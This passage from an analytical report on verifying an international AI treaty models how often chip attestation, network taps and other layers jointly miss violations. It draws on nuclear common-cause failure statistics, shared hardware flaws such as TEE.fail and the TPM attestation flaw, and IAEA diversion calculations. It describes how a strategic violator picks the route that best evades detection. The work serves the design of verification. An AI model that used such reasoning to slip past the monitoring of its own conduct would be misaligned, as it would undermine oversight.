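C(u₁, u₂, u₃) = (u₁^−θ + u₂^−θ + u₃^−θ − 2)^(−1/θ)

For a fair comparison, all three copulas have a Kendall rank correlation of one-third, which means that any two layers agree on which of two random violations is harder to detect two times out of three. The Gaussian and t copulas then have a correlation parameter of 0.5, and the Clayton copula has θ = 1. The Clayton joint miss probability is 1/(10 + 10 + 10 − 2), or 1/28. The t copula in the table has four degrees of freedom, which makes shared extremes fairly common.

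| Copula | Both of two layers miss | All three layers miss |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | 1.0% | 0.10% |
| Clayton, reversed | 1.8% | 0.45% |
| Gaussian | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| Student t | 3.8% | 2.1% |
| Clayton | 5.3% | 3.6% |

The reversed Clayton copula makes the layers' rankings agree most closely on the easiest violations instead of the hardest. Its joint miss probability is about an eighth of the ordinary Clayton figure, although overall agreement between the layers is the same. A general impression that two layers have difficulty detecting the same violations is therefore not much help in estimating the joint miss probability, which depends on whether they agree about the hardest tenth.

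*Tail dependence* measures this agreement at the extreme. It is the probability that one layer misses given that another has missed, in the limit as both miss probabilities approach zero. With the settings above, it is zero for the Gaussian copula, about 25% for the t copula and 50% for the Clayton copula.

The choice of copula affects the estimated benefit of improving the layers. Suppose better engineering cuts each layer's miss probability from 10% to 1%. Under the Gaussian copula, the chance that the taps miss a violation that attestation missed falls from 32% to 13%, so the layers' misses also overlap less. Under the Clayton copula, that chance stays at about half. A Gaussian copula is therefore a risky default if a few violations will always be hard for every layer to detect.

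Trials can't easily show which copula is right because they record only whether each layer detected a violation, not by what margin. For two layers that each miss 10%, the results give the copula at a single point, C(0.1, 0.1), and an analyst can fit any of these families to that point. For example, the Clayton copula with θ = 0.44 matches the 3.25% of the hidden-state example, and the Gaussian copula in the table already comes within 0.01 percentage points of it.

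Once the two copula families agree on how often each pair of layers misses together, they give similar results for the current layers. All three layers miss 1.53% of violations under the adjusted Clayton copula and 1.56% under the Gaussian, compared with 1.68% under the hidden-state model. But the two copulas still give different forecasts for better layers. At a miss probability of 1%, the chance that a second layer repeats the first one's miss would be 24% under the adjusted Clayton copula and 13% under the Gaussian. The Verifier could not determine which forecast to believe from any trial on today's layers unless the devices also recorded a score for how suspicious each case looked.

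### Estimating the models from sparse data

Even a realistic model can give poor estimates when there are few failures to fit it to. Kelly and Hemphill (1988), in *Estimation Techniques for Common Cause Failure Events*, tested this by simulation because real records were too sparse to show which method was right. They generated 1,000 failure histories for each combination of settings, with groups of three, five and nine components, and compared each method's estimates with the true probabilities.

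Many histories contained very little data on common-cause failures. In one setting with three components and 100,000 hours of operation, 762 of the 1,000 histories had no common-cause failures. In 83 of the other 238, every common-cause failure affected exactly two components, so the basic binomial failure rate equations gave no usable answer.

For three components with data from similar plants, nearly all the methods gave reasonable results when they could be calculated. But the beta factor became much too pessimistic for larger groups. With nine components, it overestimated some of the rarest failure combinations by a factor of up to about 100 million. The binomial failure rate model did best on very rare failures that nobody had observed, provided the simulated data followed that model and the analyst could identify lethal shocks and the single failures caused by shocks.

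Kelly and Hemphill then violated the model's assumptions by adding extra failures of two, three and all five components in a group of five. The true probability that four particular components would fail together was 2.2 in 10 million. The beta factor model overestimated it by a factor of about 47,000, and the versions of the binomial failure rate model overestimated it by factors of between 500 and 3,800. More data barely improved the estimates because the model had the wrong form. Some versions without separate lethal shocks dangerously underestimated the probability that all five components would fail, with estimates averaging about a fifth of the true value.

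Direct counting, which divides the number of events of each kind by the operating time, was nearly unbiased when there were events to count, but it often gave zero for combinations that had not yet occurred. Bayesian priors removed the zeros but usually produced overestimates. When the histories came from three dissimilar plants, every method could badly overestimate joint failures at the plant that had the fewest.

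The three-layer example can't produce a thousandfold error, because the joint miss probability is 0.1% under independence and can't exceed 10%. But a count of zero triple misses can still mislead. If the hidden-state model were true, 50 trial violations would produce no triple miss about 43% of the time, and direct counting would then give a combined detection probability of 100%.

Kelly and Hemphill also prove that for exactly three components, the basic binomial failure rate model gives the same estimates as direct counting, as long as its equations have a solution, because it has three parameters to fit three counts. So a good fit to three layers is no evidence that concealment works like a shock.

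Records from larger groups can test common-cause models, and the results aren't always favourable. Pandey's *Statistical Analysis of Common Cause Failure Data to Support Safety and Reliability* compares several models on diesel generators in groups of four. The records contained 19 double failures, two triple failures and eight failures of all four. The binomial failure rate model implies about eight triple failures instead of two, and its rate for all four failing is 42% above the recorded rate. The alpha factor and multiple Greek letter models reproduce the recorded rates because they rearrange the counts.

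A further problem is that a shock that defeats nothing usually leaves no record. Kvam found that the fit to the data could therefore keep improving as the estimate of p became tiny and the estimated number of unseen shocks became enormous. To correct this, Kvam estimated the missing counts, refitted the model and repeated, while pulling the estimate of unseen shocks towards zero. This often worked, but Kvam couldn't say how strong the pull should be.

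### Whether the extra realism is worth having

The main argument for shock models is that they describe the mechanism. Kvam argues that shocks and their effects need not depend on the size of the group, so an analyst can apply the same parameters to groups that nobody has built yet. Ratio models need separate conversion rules to do this. This would be useful for a treaty, where trials might cover three layers and the agreement six. Kvam acknowledges that others, including Atwood, disagree. In the table above, lethal shocks too rare to identify in three-layer trials doubled the six-layer result.

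A single p is also doubtful for layers that work so differently. Pandey warns that components may not be equally vulnerable to a shock because their location, internal structure and age differ. A concealment effort might silence nearly every witness but barely affect a chip's signature. If it raises the three miss probabilities to 0.9, 0.55 and 0.2 instead of 0.55 each, the average is unchanged, but the joint miss probability falls from 1.68% to about 1.0%. Giving each layer its own p would correct this but add two parameters.

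A model more complex than the simplest one can be reasonable even when data are scarce. In *The binomial failure rate common-cause model with WinBUGS*, Atwood and Kelly (2009) recommend the model especially when few failures have been observed, though they note that engineers had not used it much in recent years. WinBUGS, a free program for Bayesian estimation, makes the calculation easy. The model's assumptions then make up for the missing failures, which helps if they are roughly right. The simulations with extra failures show how large the error can be if they are wrong.

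For AI layers, a good compromise would be to use the hidden-state model without assuming that all its parameters are known. Reactor operators have to infer shocks from what broke, but the organisers of a trial can decide how hard the red team tries to hide, so they can measure the miss probabilities under ordinary and strong concealment separately. They can't measure μ, because it depends on what a real government would do, and a government that was serious about cheating might make the strong effort every time. In the example, the three layers together detect 98.3% of violations on average, but only 83.4% of those accompanied by a strong effort, and the second figure doesn't depend on μ.

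## Hardware flaws shared by several chip vendors

Some failure records exist for layers built from chips and electronics, because researchers and manufacturers regularly publish security flaws in computer hardware. Some of these flaws affect several companies' products. Buying the taps and the AI chips from different companies may therefore hardly lower β if both companies use the same flawed component. The public record might show how often different companies share a flaw.

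### Five flaws that crossed company lines

In January 2017, researchers found that software in security chips from the German manufacturer Infineon produced weak keys for RSA, a common method of encryption and digital signature. Nemec, Sys and colleagues (2017), in *ROCA*, put the worst-case cost of recovering one common type of secret key at about $40,000 of rented computing. Anyone who did so could forge the owner's signature. Certified products had contained the flaw since at least 2012. The researchers told Infineon in February and the public in October, by which time several large companies had released updates. CERT/CC's *Infineon RSA library does not properly generate RSA key pairs* (2017) lists 13 affected companies, including Microsoft, Google and Lenovo. (CERT/CC is an American centre that coordinates reports of security flaws.)

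Spectre and Meltdown, which became public in January 2018, let one program read data that the processor should have kept from it. CERT/CC's *CPU hardware vulnerable to side-channel attacks* (2018) lists 46 companies and software projects, with 36 marked as affected, three as unaffected and seven as unknown. Only a handful of the 36 design processors, and most of the others write software or build computers. Updates reduced the danger, but the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned in *Meltdown and Spectre Side-Channel Vulnerability Guidance* that Spectre was hard to patch because it came from the processors' architecture. More than eight years later, Kovacs (2026) reported yet another version in *New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks*.

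Many servers contain a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that lets administrators control the server remotely. Much of the industry uses MegaRAC, controller software supplied by the firm AMI. H-ISAC (2022), a security group for the health sector, listed 15 companies that used it, including Nvidia, Huawei and Inspur. In March 2025 AMI patched a MegaRAC flaw that let attackers take over a server without a valid login. SecurityWeek reported that the flaw affected products from HPE, Asus, ASRock and Lenovo.

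Each server maker then had to build AMI's patch into its own updates. The dates are uncertain even for such a well-known flaw. The Hacker News (2025) reported in March that Lenovo had already released its update, but itwbennett's *Vendors Slowly Patch Critical MegaRAC Flaw* quoted an article that dated the release to April 17. By June attackers were using the flaw. It was the first flaw in a management controller to appear on the US government's list of exploited flaws, according to *A Historic First* by Eclypsium, the security firm that discovered the flaw.

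Several attacks published in 2025 let anyone with physical access to a server's memory defeat confidential computing. SecurityWeek reported that one of them, TEE.fail, worked on Intel and AMD systems and exposed attestation keys that an attacker could also use against Nvidia's confidential computing. Intel and AMD had known about an earlier attack of this kind since February 2025. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no fix because physical attacks are out of scope, and Intel also treats them as out of scope in *TEE.fail* (2025). The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (September 2026) describes another attack on both companies' systems that needs only brief physical access.

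The case most like a treaty problem came in 2026 and involved the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a component that stores keys and attests to the software a computer has started. The Trusted Computing Group, the industry body behind the standard, publishes reference code that manufacturers build into their own TPMs. According to its *TPM 2.0 Improper Object Slot Reuse* (2026), every revision of that code up to 2025 contained a flaw that let an attacker falsify attestations. The attacker needs high-level control of the machine, which a data centre's owner already has.

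Intel's researchers reported the TPM flaw, and AMD's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Reference Code Errata* lists fixes dated between May 8 and August 19, 2026. ThreatCluster's *Vulnerabilities Found in TPM 2.0 Affecting AMD and Intel Processors* (2026) reports that many Intel processors also had the flaw. AMD's list mostly covers desktop, laptop and embedded processors, so it isn't clear how many AI servers were vulnerable. Engineers can normally use attestation to prove that a machine has received a patch, but Trusted Computing Group (2026) advises extra caution when the patch repairs the TPM itself.

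Baker and colleagues want highly vetted, open-source hardware designs for secure boot and confidential computing, and want them used in the leading AI chips. Any flaw that survived the vetting would reach every company that used the design, much as the TPM flaw spread across vendors and as a flaw in a shared operating system would.

### Cryptography that every vendor uses

Signed attestations and encrypted records depend on a few standard cryptographic methods, so a mathematical breakthrough against one method could affect every vendor at once, including those whose products contain no mistakes. The Infineon flaw was narrower because it came from one company's code, and RSA keys made with other software were not affected.

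In November 2026, Google DeepMind's AI agents, guided by human experts, found two weaknesses in RSA with outdated 1,024-bit keys, according to Digg's *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA* (2026). The work took only weeks. One weakness gets around older protections for signatures, and the other concerns breaking keys in bulk.

On November 30 Anthropic released four papers by an internal Claude model on lattice problems. Lattice problems are the mathematical basis of several methods meant to replace RSA, which a large quantum computer could break. The Record's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026) reports that one paper describes a new attack, while the other three strengthen the case for some lattice systems.

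The attack needs a quantum computer, and the Cryptography Incident Review Group concluded in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that it does not defeat ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the US standards for exchanging keys and for signatures. The group expects the attack to improve but still advises organisations to adopt these standards. The US standards agency said in *NIST Statement on Implications of Recent Research on Cryptographic Security* (2026) that it remained confident in its standards. A chip that signed its attestations with ML-DSA would therefore still be trustworthy, but one that relied on 1,024-bit RSA would need stronger keys.

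That week, US officials also urged a faster switch to the new methods because of unpublished discoveries about cryptography now in use, although they saw no immediate, widespread threat. Britain's cybersecurity agency said these discoveries were separate from Anthropic's, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). People outside government don't know which method has the weakness or how serious it is, so they can't include it in a count.

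The switch to post-quantum methods will leave vendors depending on the same mathematics. Intel plans to add these methods to its confidential computing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*, and its competitors will probably choose the same standards. A treaty could reduce this dependence by requiring every attestation to carry two signatures made with unrelated methods. If each method had a 1% chance of failing during the life of the treaty (an illustrative figure) and the failures were independent, the chance that both would fail would be 0.01%. But a second signature wouldn't help if somebody copied both keys from the chip that stores them, and TEE.fail showed that attackers can extract attestation keys.

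### Counting how many vendors each flaw hits

An analyst can use the record to estimate something like the alpha factors used for nuclear plants by defining a population of flaws, counting how many vendors each one affects, and calculating the share that affects one vendor, two vendors, and so on.

As a demonstration, take nine attacks on confidential computing from AMD, Intel and Nvidia since February 2025. They are examples and do not make up a complete list. Six affected one vendor:

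- an AMD flaw in checking processor updates, which Unmitigated Risk dates to February 2025
- the AMD flaw described in AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*
- Mior and Skyfall, two attacks on AMD systems covered by The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026)
- Wiretap, a physical attack on Intel memory
- TDXRay, a method of spying on Intel's protected programs

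Two more, Battering RAM and DDRop, affected Intel and AMD, and TEE.fail affected all three vendors. The fractions are therefore α1 = 6/9, α2 = 2/9 and α3 = 1/9. The conversion from alpha factors to β gives the share of an average vendor's flaws that at least one other vendor also has:

β = (2 × 2 + 3 × 1) / (6 + 2 × 2 + 3 × 1) = 7/13, or 54%

This is far higher than any β in the nuclear records, but it depends heavily on what the analyst counts.

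| How the flaws are counted | One vendor | Two vendors | Three vendors | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 6 | 2 | 1 | 54% |
| TDXRay also counted against AMD | 5 | 3 | 1 | 64% |
| Four physical memory attacks merged into one | 5 | 0 | 1 | 38% |
| Merged, with 20 routine single-vendor flaws added | 25 | 0 | 1 | 11% |

Each of these choices is defensible. The TDXRay research used Intel systems, but AMD's *TDXRay* says that the techniques fall within behaviours AMD had already documented and ruled out of scope. An analyst could take that as a sign that AMD has the weakness too. The memory attacks can be merged because they are closely related, and Intel notes that TEE.fail extends the same researchers' work on Wiretap. AMD (2026) lists many routine flaws that affect only its own processors. The table's figure of 20 is invented, but adding that many cuts β from 38% to 11%.

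TEE.fail is also hard to classify. Attackers reach Nvidia's system through keys taken from Intel or AMD hardware, so Nvidia's chips might have no flaw of their own. Counting TEE.fail against Intel and AMD alone would lower β only to 50% but would reduce α3 to zero. An analyst could instead model Nvidia's exposure as an explicit dependency, as in the nuclear studies of digital systems.

Some flaws are in a protocol rather than in a vendor's chip. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes a weakness in a protocol that lets a user check an attestation while opening a secure connection. The user can verify a genuine server and still end up connected to a compromised one. Researchers tried seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. The weakness affected products from Meta and Edgeless Systems.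 An analyst could count it against no chip vendor, or against every vendor whose chips people use with the protocol.

### How much of the time a shared flaw is open

Fractions of flaws do not give the probability of a miss. That also depends on how often shared flaws appear and how long they last. If they appear at a rate of λ per year and stay open for an average of D years, then

share of time exposed ≈ λ × D

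Suppose, for illustration, that a shared flaw appears once every four years (λ = 0.25 per year) and stays open for six months (D = 0.5 years). The formula then puts the share of time with an open flaw at λD = 0.25 × 0.5, or 12.5%. This counts any overlap between flaws twice. If flaws appear at random, the exact share is 1 − e^(−λD), or 11.8%.

The five historical cases show how hard it is to choose D. Infineon's flaw was open for about 8.5 months, from the researchers' report until publication, by which time updates were available. MITRE's *CVE-2024-54085* (2025), the official record of the AMI flaw, dates the flaw's identification number to November 28, 2024, about 4.6 months before the later of the two dates for Lenovo's update. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-6726* (2026) dates the TPM flaw's number to April 20, 2026, four months before AMD's last listed fix. The next table adds up these periods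 over the 118 months from February 2017 to November 2026, counting overlaps only once.

| Flaws counted | Months exposed | Share of the period |
|---|---|---|
| Infineon, AMI and TPM | 17 | 14% |
| Those three and the memory attacks, open since February 2025 | 33 | 28% |
| All five, with Spectre open since January 2018 | 115 | 98% |

These shares are illustrative too, because the five cases are a selection and some machines stayed unpatched after an update came out. Starting the period with the first report also raises the shares slightly. The main uncertainty is whether to count Spectre as open, because researchers keep finding new versions after vendors patch the known ones. Spectre also leaks data, which might or might not help a state hide a training run.

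The period of exposure could start even earlier, when the flaw is introduced. Infineon's flaw existed for about five years before anyone reported it, and a state that had found it first could have used it for up to five years. If one such flaw appeared every four years, λD, the average number of shared flaws open at once, would be 1.25, and the chance that at least one was open at any given moment would be 71%.

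To calculate the probability of a joint miss from exposure, the analyst also needs u, the probability that an open flaw lets this violation past both layers. Suppose chip attestation and network taps each miss 10% of violations. With 12.5% exposure and a u of 0.2, shared flaws would let 2.5% of violations past both layers, which corresponds to a β of 25%. In this example, u cannot exceed 0.8, because above that value shared flaws alone would make each layer miss more than 10% of violations. The analyst can therefore use the record of flaws to check the assumed miss probability of each layer as well as β.

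A violator can choose when to act. In the example with one flaw every four years, a state that could wait up to two years would have about a 46% chance of finding a shared flaw open at some point. It would still have to finish the prohibited work before the flaw was repaired, and six months might not be enough for a long training run.

A flaw is more dangerous before it is published, because afterwards the Verifier can stop relying on attestations and send more inspectors until the updates arrive. The AMI and TPM flaws became public three to four months after the dates of their identification numbers. During those months the manufacturers knew about the flaws, but a Verifier probably didn't.

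### Who looks for flaws, and who keeps them secret

Researchers often look for variations on flaws they already know. Eclypsium had studied AMI's software for years, and the 2025 flaw resembled one it had disclosed in 2023. SecurityWeek reported that it was initially unclear whether the new flaw came from an incomplete patch for the old one. A researcher with a working attack on one vendor will naturally try it on others, which raises the number of recorded shared flaws. But many researchers test only one vendor's products, so a flaw that a competitor also has may be recorded as a single-vendor flaw, which lowers the fraction of recorded flaws that are shared.

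The record also omits flaws that governments and criminals have found and kept secret. This probably makes the estimate of β too low as well as that of λ, because a flaw that works against several vendors' products is especially useful to an intelligence service, which therefore has more reason to keep it secret.

Severity scores are a poor guide to which flaws matter for a treaty. On the usual ten-point scale, the AMI flaw scored 10, the Infineon flaw 8.8 and the TPM flaw that allowed false attestations 8.5. These scores mostly reflect the danger to an owner from an attacker, but under a treaty the owner may be the attacker. The AMI flaw would add little to a host state's existing access to its own servers, though it would be much more serious in a trusted cluster that both sides are supposed to control. ThreatCluster treats the TPM flaws as less worrying for private users because an attacker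 needs privileged access to the machine, but a host state would already have that access.

Physical attacks matter more for the same reason. Researchers who developed one of the 2025 memory attacks suggested that rogue employees, law enforcement or somebody in the supply chain might carry it out, according to SecurityWeek. A host state could use all of these routes. Chip makers have little commercial reason to defend against their own customers, so such flaws can remain unfixed for years. There are exceptions, such as the fixes AMD issued in December 2025 for one physical attack that it considered out of scope. Baker and colleagues also propose tamper-proof enclosures for servers, which could make physical access much harder even without changes to the chips.

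AI is making all these historical rates less reliable. If it raised the discovery of shared flaws from one every four years to one a year, and repairs still took six months, a shared flaw would be open about 39% of the time. If repairs took only one month, exposure would fall to about 8%, below the original 11.8%. AI can help write patches, but installing them is often the slow part. Eclypsium said the AMI update required taking machines out of service, and CERT/CC considered it impractical to replace every processor with the Spectre flaw. Exposure could easily rise in the next few years, though over a longer period faster discovery should use up the stock of old flaws if the people who find them report them.

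### Limits that the count can set

Even if the five cases were a complete list of shared flaws, five events in just under ten years would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate from one every six years to slightly more than one a year. If repairs took six months, exposure would be between about 8% and 45%.

The count makes a β of zero hard to defend for layers built from ordinary commercial hardware. It can also give a rough minimum for exposure, but not a maximum, because nobody knows how many secret flaws exist. The minimum is valid only if the treaty's equipment resembles the products in the record and the analyst counts only flaws that a host state could use. A long period without a newly reported shared flaw would not show that none exist, since the Infineon flaw went unreported for about five years.

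None of these figures applies to whistleblowers or interviews.

The record is also limited because it compares vendors, while β for a treaty depends on flaws shared between layers. A flaw in both Intel and AMD processors may not affect a network tap. A simple tap made from specially designed parts might contain none of the components in the five cases, while one built on an ordinary server board with a TPM and AMI's software could share several flaws with the machines it monitors. For any real pair of devices, an analyst could check the known flaws against both parts lists and count how many would have affected both devices.

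## How IAEA inspectors combine detection probabilities

Records of failed pumps and hardware flaws describe accidental failures, but the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, has to plan for an opponent who chooses how to cheat. Its analysts first look for the diversion plan most likely to go undetected, then multiply miss probabilities much as in the three-layer example.

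### What the inspectors calculate

A plant operator declares what each container holds, and inspectors measure a random sample of the containers. In *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards*, Bevill, Krieger and colleagues describe the agency's main metric, the detection probability, which is the chance that inspectors identify at least one falsified item if the state has diverted one significant quantity of material. An item is falsified if its contents differ from the declaration, usually because somebody has removed material.

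A *significant quantity* is roughly the amount of nuclear material from which a state might be able to make one nuclear explosive. For plutonium it is 8 kg. In Bevill and colleagues' example of an enrichment plant, it is 75 kg of uranium-235 in enriched uranium, 10,000 kg of natural uranium or 20,000 kg of depleted uranium, which is left over from enrichment. The safeguards agreement doesn't contain these figures. According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, a technical advisory group spent several years turning phrases such as "significant quantities" and "risk of detection" into numbers.

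Inspectors plan their samples one stratum at a time. The IAEA defines a *stratum* as a group of items with similar physical and chemical characteristics, whose declared values come from the same accounting method. All the cylinders of natural uranium at a plant could form one stratum.

### Selecting and recognising a falsified item

Suppose a stratum holds N items with x kilograms each, and the diverter takes M kilograms in equal shares from r of them. Each falsified item is then missing a fraction f = M/(xr) of its contents.

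Inspectors have to select a falsified item before they can recognise it. If they draw n items at random, the chance that exactly i of them are falsified is

P(i) = (r choose i) × (N − r choose n − i) / (N choose n)

where "a choose b" is the number of ways to pick b items out of a.

They then have to notice the shortage. An instrument has a typical relative error, δ, and inspectors treat an item as falsified if it measures more than 3δ below its declared value. If the errors follow a normal distribution, one measurement exposes a falsified item with probability

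p = 1 − Φ[(3δ − f) / ((1 − f)δ)]

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For example, an instrument with an error of 5% has its alarm level at a 15% shortage. It nearly always exposes an item that lacks 40% of its contents, exposes half of those that lack 15%, and exposes about one in fifty of those that lack 5%.

All i falsified items in the sample escape with probability (1 − p)^i. Averaging over i gives

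detection probability = 1 − Σ P(i)(1 − p)^i

If inspectors use several instruments, each measures its own part of the sample and adds similar terms.

The diverter controls r, so Bevill and colleagues calculate the result for many values of r and report the lowest. Their plant has 600 cylinders of natural uranium, each holding 8,000 kg. Inspectors make 40 measurements with an error of 15%, 20 with an error of 5%, and 4 with an error of 0.2%. The formula gives the following results for a diversion of 10,000 kg.

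| Cylinders falsified | Missing from each | Detection probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 63% | 20% |
| 4 | 31% | 17% |
| 6 | 21% | 21% |
| 14 | 9% | 13% |
| 30 | 4% | 20% |
| 100 | 1% | 53% |

If the diverter falsifies only a few cylinders, inspectors are less likely to select one, but the shortage in each is larger and easier to detect. The diverter is least likely to be caught with about 14 falsified cylinders. Each is then short by 9%, well below the middle instrument's 15% alarm level, so most of the remaining risk of detection comes from the four precise measurements.

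*Stochastic Model Simulation for Evaluation Of Spent Fuel Pond Inventory Verification Sampling* (Joyce, Annadevula and colleagues, 2021) considers a pond with 2,500 spent nuclear fuel assemblies of 96 pins each, from which a diverter needs 384 pins. Inspectors make 25 measurements with an instrument that detects a single missing pin, 65 with one that detects when about 30% of an assembly's pins are missing, and 10 with one that detects only an empty assembly.

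The diverter's best plan is to take 28 pins from each of 14 assemblies, one pin short of the second instrument's threshold. Then 75 of the 100 measurements cannot detect anything, and the detection probability is about 13%. If the diverter instead emptied four assemblies, all 100 measurements could detect the diversion, and the detection probability would be about 15%. The two instruments that cannot detect the best plan are working properly, and their errors need not be correlated. Both miss the diversion because the diverter takes too few pins from each assembly for either to detect.

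### Splitting the diversion between strata

A state can also take part of the quantity from one stratum and part from another. The *aggregate detection probability* (ADP) is the chance that inspectors detect the diversion in at least one stratum. It is one minus the product of the strata's non-detection probabilities:

ADP = 1 − (1 − DP₁)(1 − DP₂) … (1 − DPₛ)

Each stratum's detection probability (DP) is already the lowest possible for the amount taken from that stratum. Bevill and colleagues then search for the split between strata that minimizes the aggregate DP.

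For their enrichment plant, whose figures are synthetic but realistic, the best plan they found uses two strata:

- 59.8 kg of uranium-235, or 0.798 of a significant quantity, from the enriched uranium, with a detection probability of 8.8%
- 4,040 kg, or 0.202 of a significant quantity, from the depleted uranium, with a detection probability of 2.6%

The aggregate is

1 − (1 − 0.088)(1 − 0.026) = 0.112

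or 11.2%. Taking the whole quantity from the natural uranium would give a detection probability of 13.2%, and taking it all from either of the other two strata would give at least 15.5%. So a plant whose three inspection plans each reach 13% or more has a real detection probability of about 11%. (The 2.6% may be a slip. The parameters in the paper give about 3.4% for that amount of depleted uranium, which would make the aggregate 11.9%, still below 13.2%.)

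Splitting a diversion across strata also helps the diverter at better-inspected plants. In a plutonium example with four strata, the detection probability is at least 90.8% if the diverter takes material from only one stratum, but it falls to 84.6% if the diverter takes it from several.

Multiplying miss probabilities usually makes a combined system look stronger than its parts, as it does for verification layers that all examine the same violation. The aggregate is lower here because each stratum contains only part of the violation. It can never exceed the lowest figure for a single stratum, because the diverter could take everything from that stratum.

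A search for the worst plan that leaves out some of the violator's options can only make detection look better than it is. Bevill and colleagues test a grid of possible splits, and a coarse grid can miss the one that best suits the violator. In the plutonium example, the coarsest grid gave a detection probability of 90.8%, and finer grids lowered this to 84.6%. A red team that had time to try only a few ways of evading an AI treaty would have the same bias.

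### Random samples and shared calibration

As with the spot checks on tap records, multiplying across strata is sound for the selection step because inspectors draw each stratum's sample at random after the diverter has settled on a plan. Selection makes up most of the calculation in the enrichment example. The diverter nearly empties one of 500 enriched cylinders, and inspectors measure 44 of the 500. Any of these measurements would expose the diversion if it were made on that cylinder, so the chance of detection in that stratum is 44/500, or 8.8%.

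Annadevula, Aghara and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Analysis Of Convergence And Error Propagation In Stochastic Model For Safeguards*, call this the "event independence principle". In one of their examples, detection probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 combine to 0.8, with a standard error of 0.0015 that reflects only the limited number of simulated inspections. If the misses in the two strata had a correlation of 0.2 (an illustrative value), the combined probability would be 0.75, more than 30 standard errors lower.

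Measurement is where such a correlation could come from. Burr (2016) writes a reading as

reading = true value × (1 + S + R)

R is a random error that differs for every item, and S is a systematic error shared by all the items in one inspection period. Burr, Bonner and colleagues name recalibration between inspections as the most important source of S in *An Overview of Statistical Methods used in Nuclear Safeguards*. If this month's calibration makes an instrument read 4% too high, every shortage it measures looks about four percentage points smaller.

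The basic formula leaves out S. It raises 1 − p to the power i, which is correct only if the errors are purely random. Bevill and colleagues state this assumption, and tests of individual items had always relied on it until the work that Burr describes.

The next table shows how much a shared error could matter. It assumes that each falsified item falls half a standard deviation short of the alarm level, so one measurement misses it 69% of the time. The shared error accounts for a fifth of the total variance, as in one of Burr's examples, where the random error is 10% and the systematic error 5%.

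| Falsified items measured | All missed if errors are purely random | All missed if a fifth of the variance is shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 69% |
| 5 | 16% | 24% |
| 10 | 2.5% | 9.7% |
| 20 | 0.06% | 3.0% |

With 20 items, the basic formula gives a chance of escaping detection that is nearly 50 times too low, because taking more measurements averages out R but leaves S unchanged. Shared calibration matters a great deal when the diverter takes a little from many items, but it matters little when inspectors are unlikely to select more than one falsified item, as in the enrichment example.

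Researchers from the University of Massachusetts Lowell, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory and other institutions have simulated thousands of inspections to test some of the IAEA's assumptions, including that a diverter takes the same amount from every falsified item. Joyce and colleagues took a sampling plan for a pond of 2,000 fuel assemblies that has a 50% chance of detecting the diversion under that assumption, and tried it on a diverter who removes four pins from 21 assemblies and 30 pins from another ten. The simulation detected this diverter about 91% of the time. The same formula gives detection probabilities of about 76% to 84% for the four other unequal splits listed in the paper. The equal-amounts assumption was therefore cautious for this pond.

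An earlier paper had argued that the order in which inspectors use their instruments affects detection. In the simulation, Joyce and colleagues got a detection probability of 91% in both orders. They found the error in the earlier paper's algebra and proved that the order never matters in this type of problem.

Other assumptions are less settled. Norman, Krieger and Burr (2017), in *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans*, point out that the plans assume all items in a stratum hold the same mass before any diversion. Gazze, Aghara and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Safeguards Statistical Assumptions Via Stochastic Simulation*, varied the assumed size of the measurement errors. They also replaced the normal curve with curves fitted to readings they took while removing plates from fuel elements. They found that measurements meant to catch partial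 shortages behave in complicated ways. Their list of assumptions to test does not include a calibration error shared between items.

### The strategic violator

The IAEA's method suggests a serious objection to using failure statistics for treaty verification. A beta factor estimated from pump records is an average over causes of accidental failure, weighted by how often each one occurs. A state that intends to cheat would choose whichever cause would best help it avoid detection. On this view, better records of accidental failures would make the estimate more precise, but it still wouldn't measure the chance of detecting deliberate cheating.

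Suppose, for illustration, that on most routes three verification layers miss violations independently, and all three miss the same violation 0.1% of the time. On one route, which uses stolen signing keys, all three miss 5% of the time. The average probability that all three miss depends on how common the stolen-key route is.

| Share of violations using stolen keys | Average joint miss | Joint miss if the violator picks the best route |
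|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.105% | 5% |
| 1% | 0.149% | 5% |
| 10% | 0.59% | 5% |

A state that knows about the stolen keys will use them, so the relevant joint miss probability is 5% and the combined detection probability is 95%. Evidence that such thefts are rare would lower the average joint miss probability but would not make the Verifier any safer.

This criticism is correct about averaging over the violator's own choices, but it does not rule out probability altogether, because the 5% is itself a probability. A state that decides to use stolen keys cannot control whether the Verifier has quietly replaced them or whether an engineer will talk. The sensible procedure is to take the worst case over what the violator chooses and average over what it can neither control nor find out. Bevill and colleagues do this by minimising over the diverter's plan and averaging over the random sample.

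Under this procedure, failure statistics still help analysts list the routes, since a state might deliberately exploit a flaw that once disabled two devices by accident. The statistics can also set a lower bound. If a state could exploit each recorded cause, the joint miss probability against a strategic violator is at least the recorded average, because an average over several routes can't exceed the highest value among them.

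The worst case can also be too pessimistic, because a state may not know which route is best and testing them could expose it. If it thought the stolen keys and an ordinary route were equally promising and picked one at random, the joint miss probability would be 2.55%. But a Verifier could rely on that lower figure only if it knew what the state believed, and one successful act of espionage could change those beliefs.

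### The reply from inspection games

Game theorists have studied strategic violators since the early 1960s, when the US arms control agency commissioned some of the first work. Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues (1996), in *Inspection games in arms control*, look for the best inspection scheme, assuming that any violation will be strategic. In *Compliance Quantified*, Avenhaus and Canty combine this approach with the statistics of measurement.

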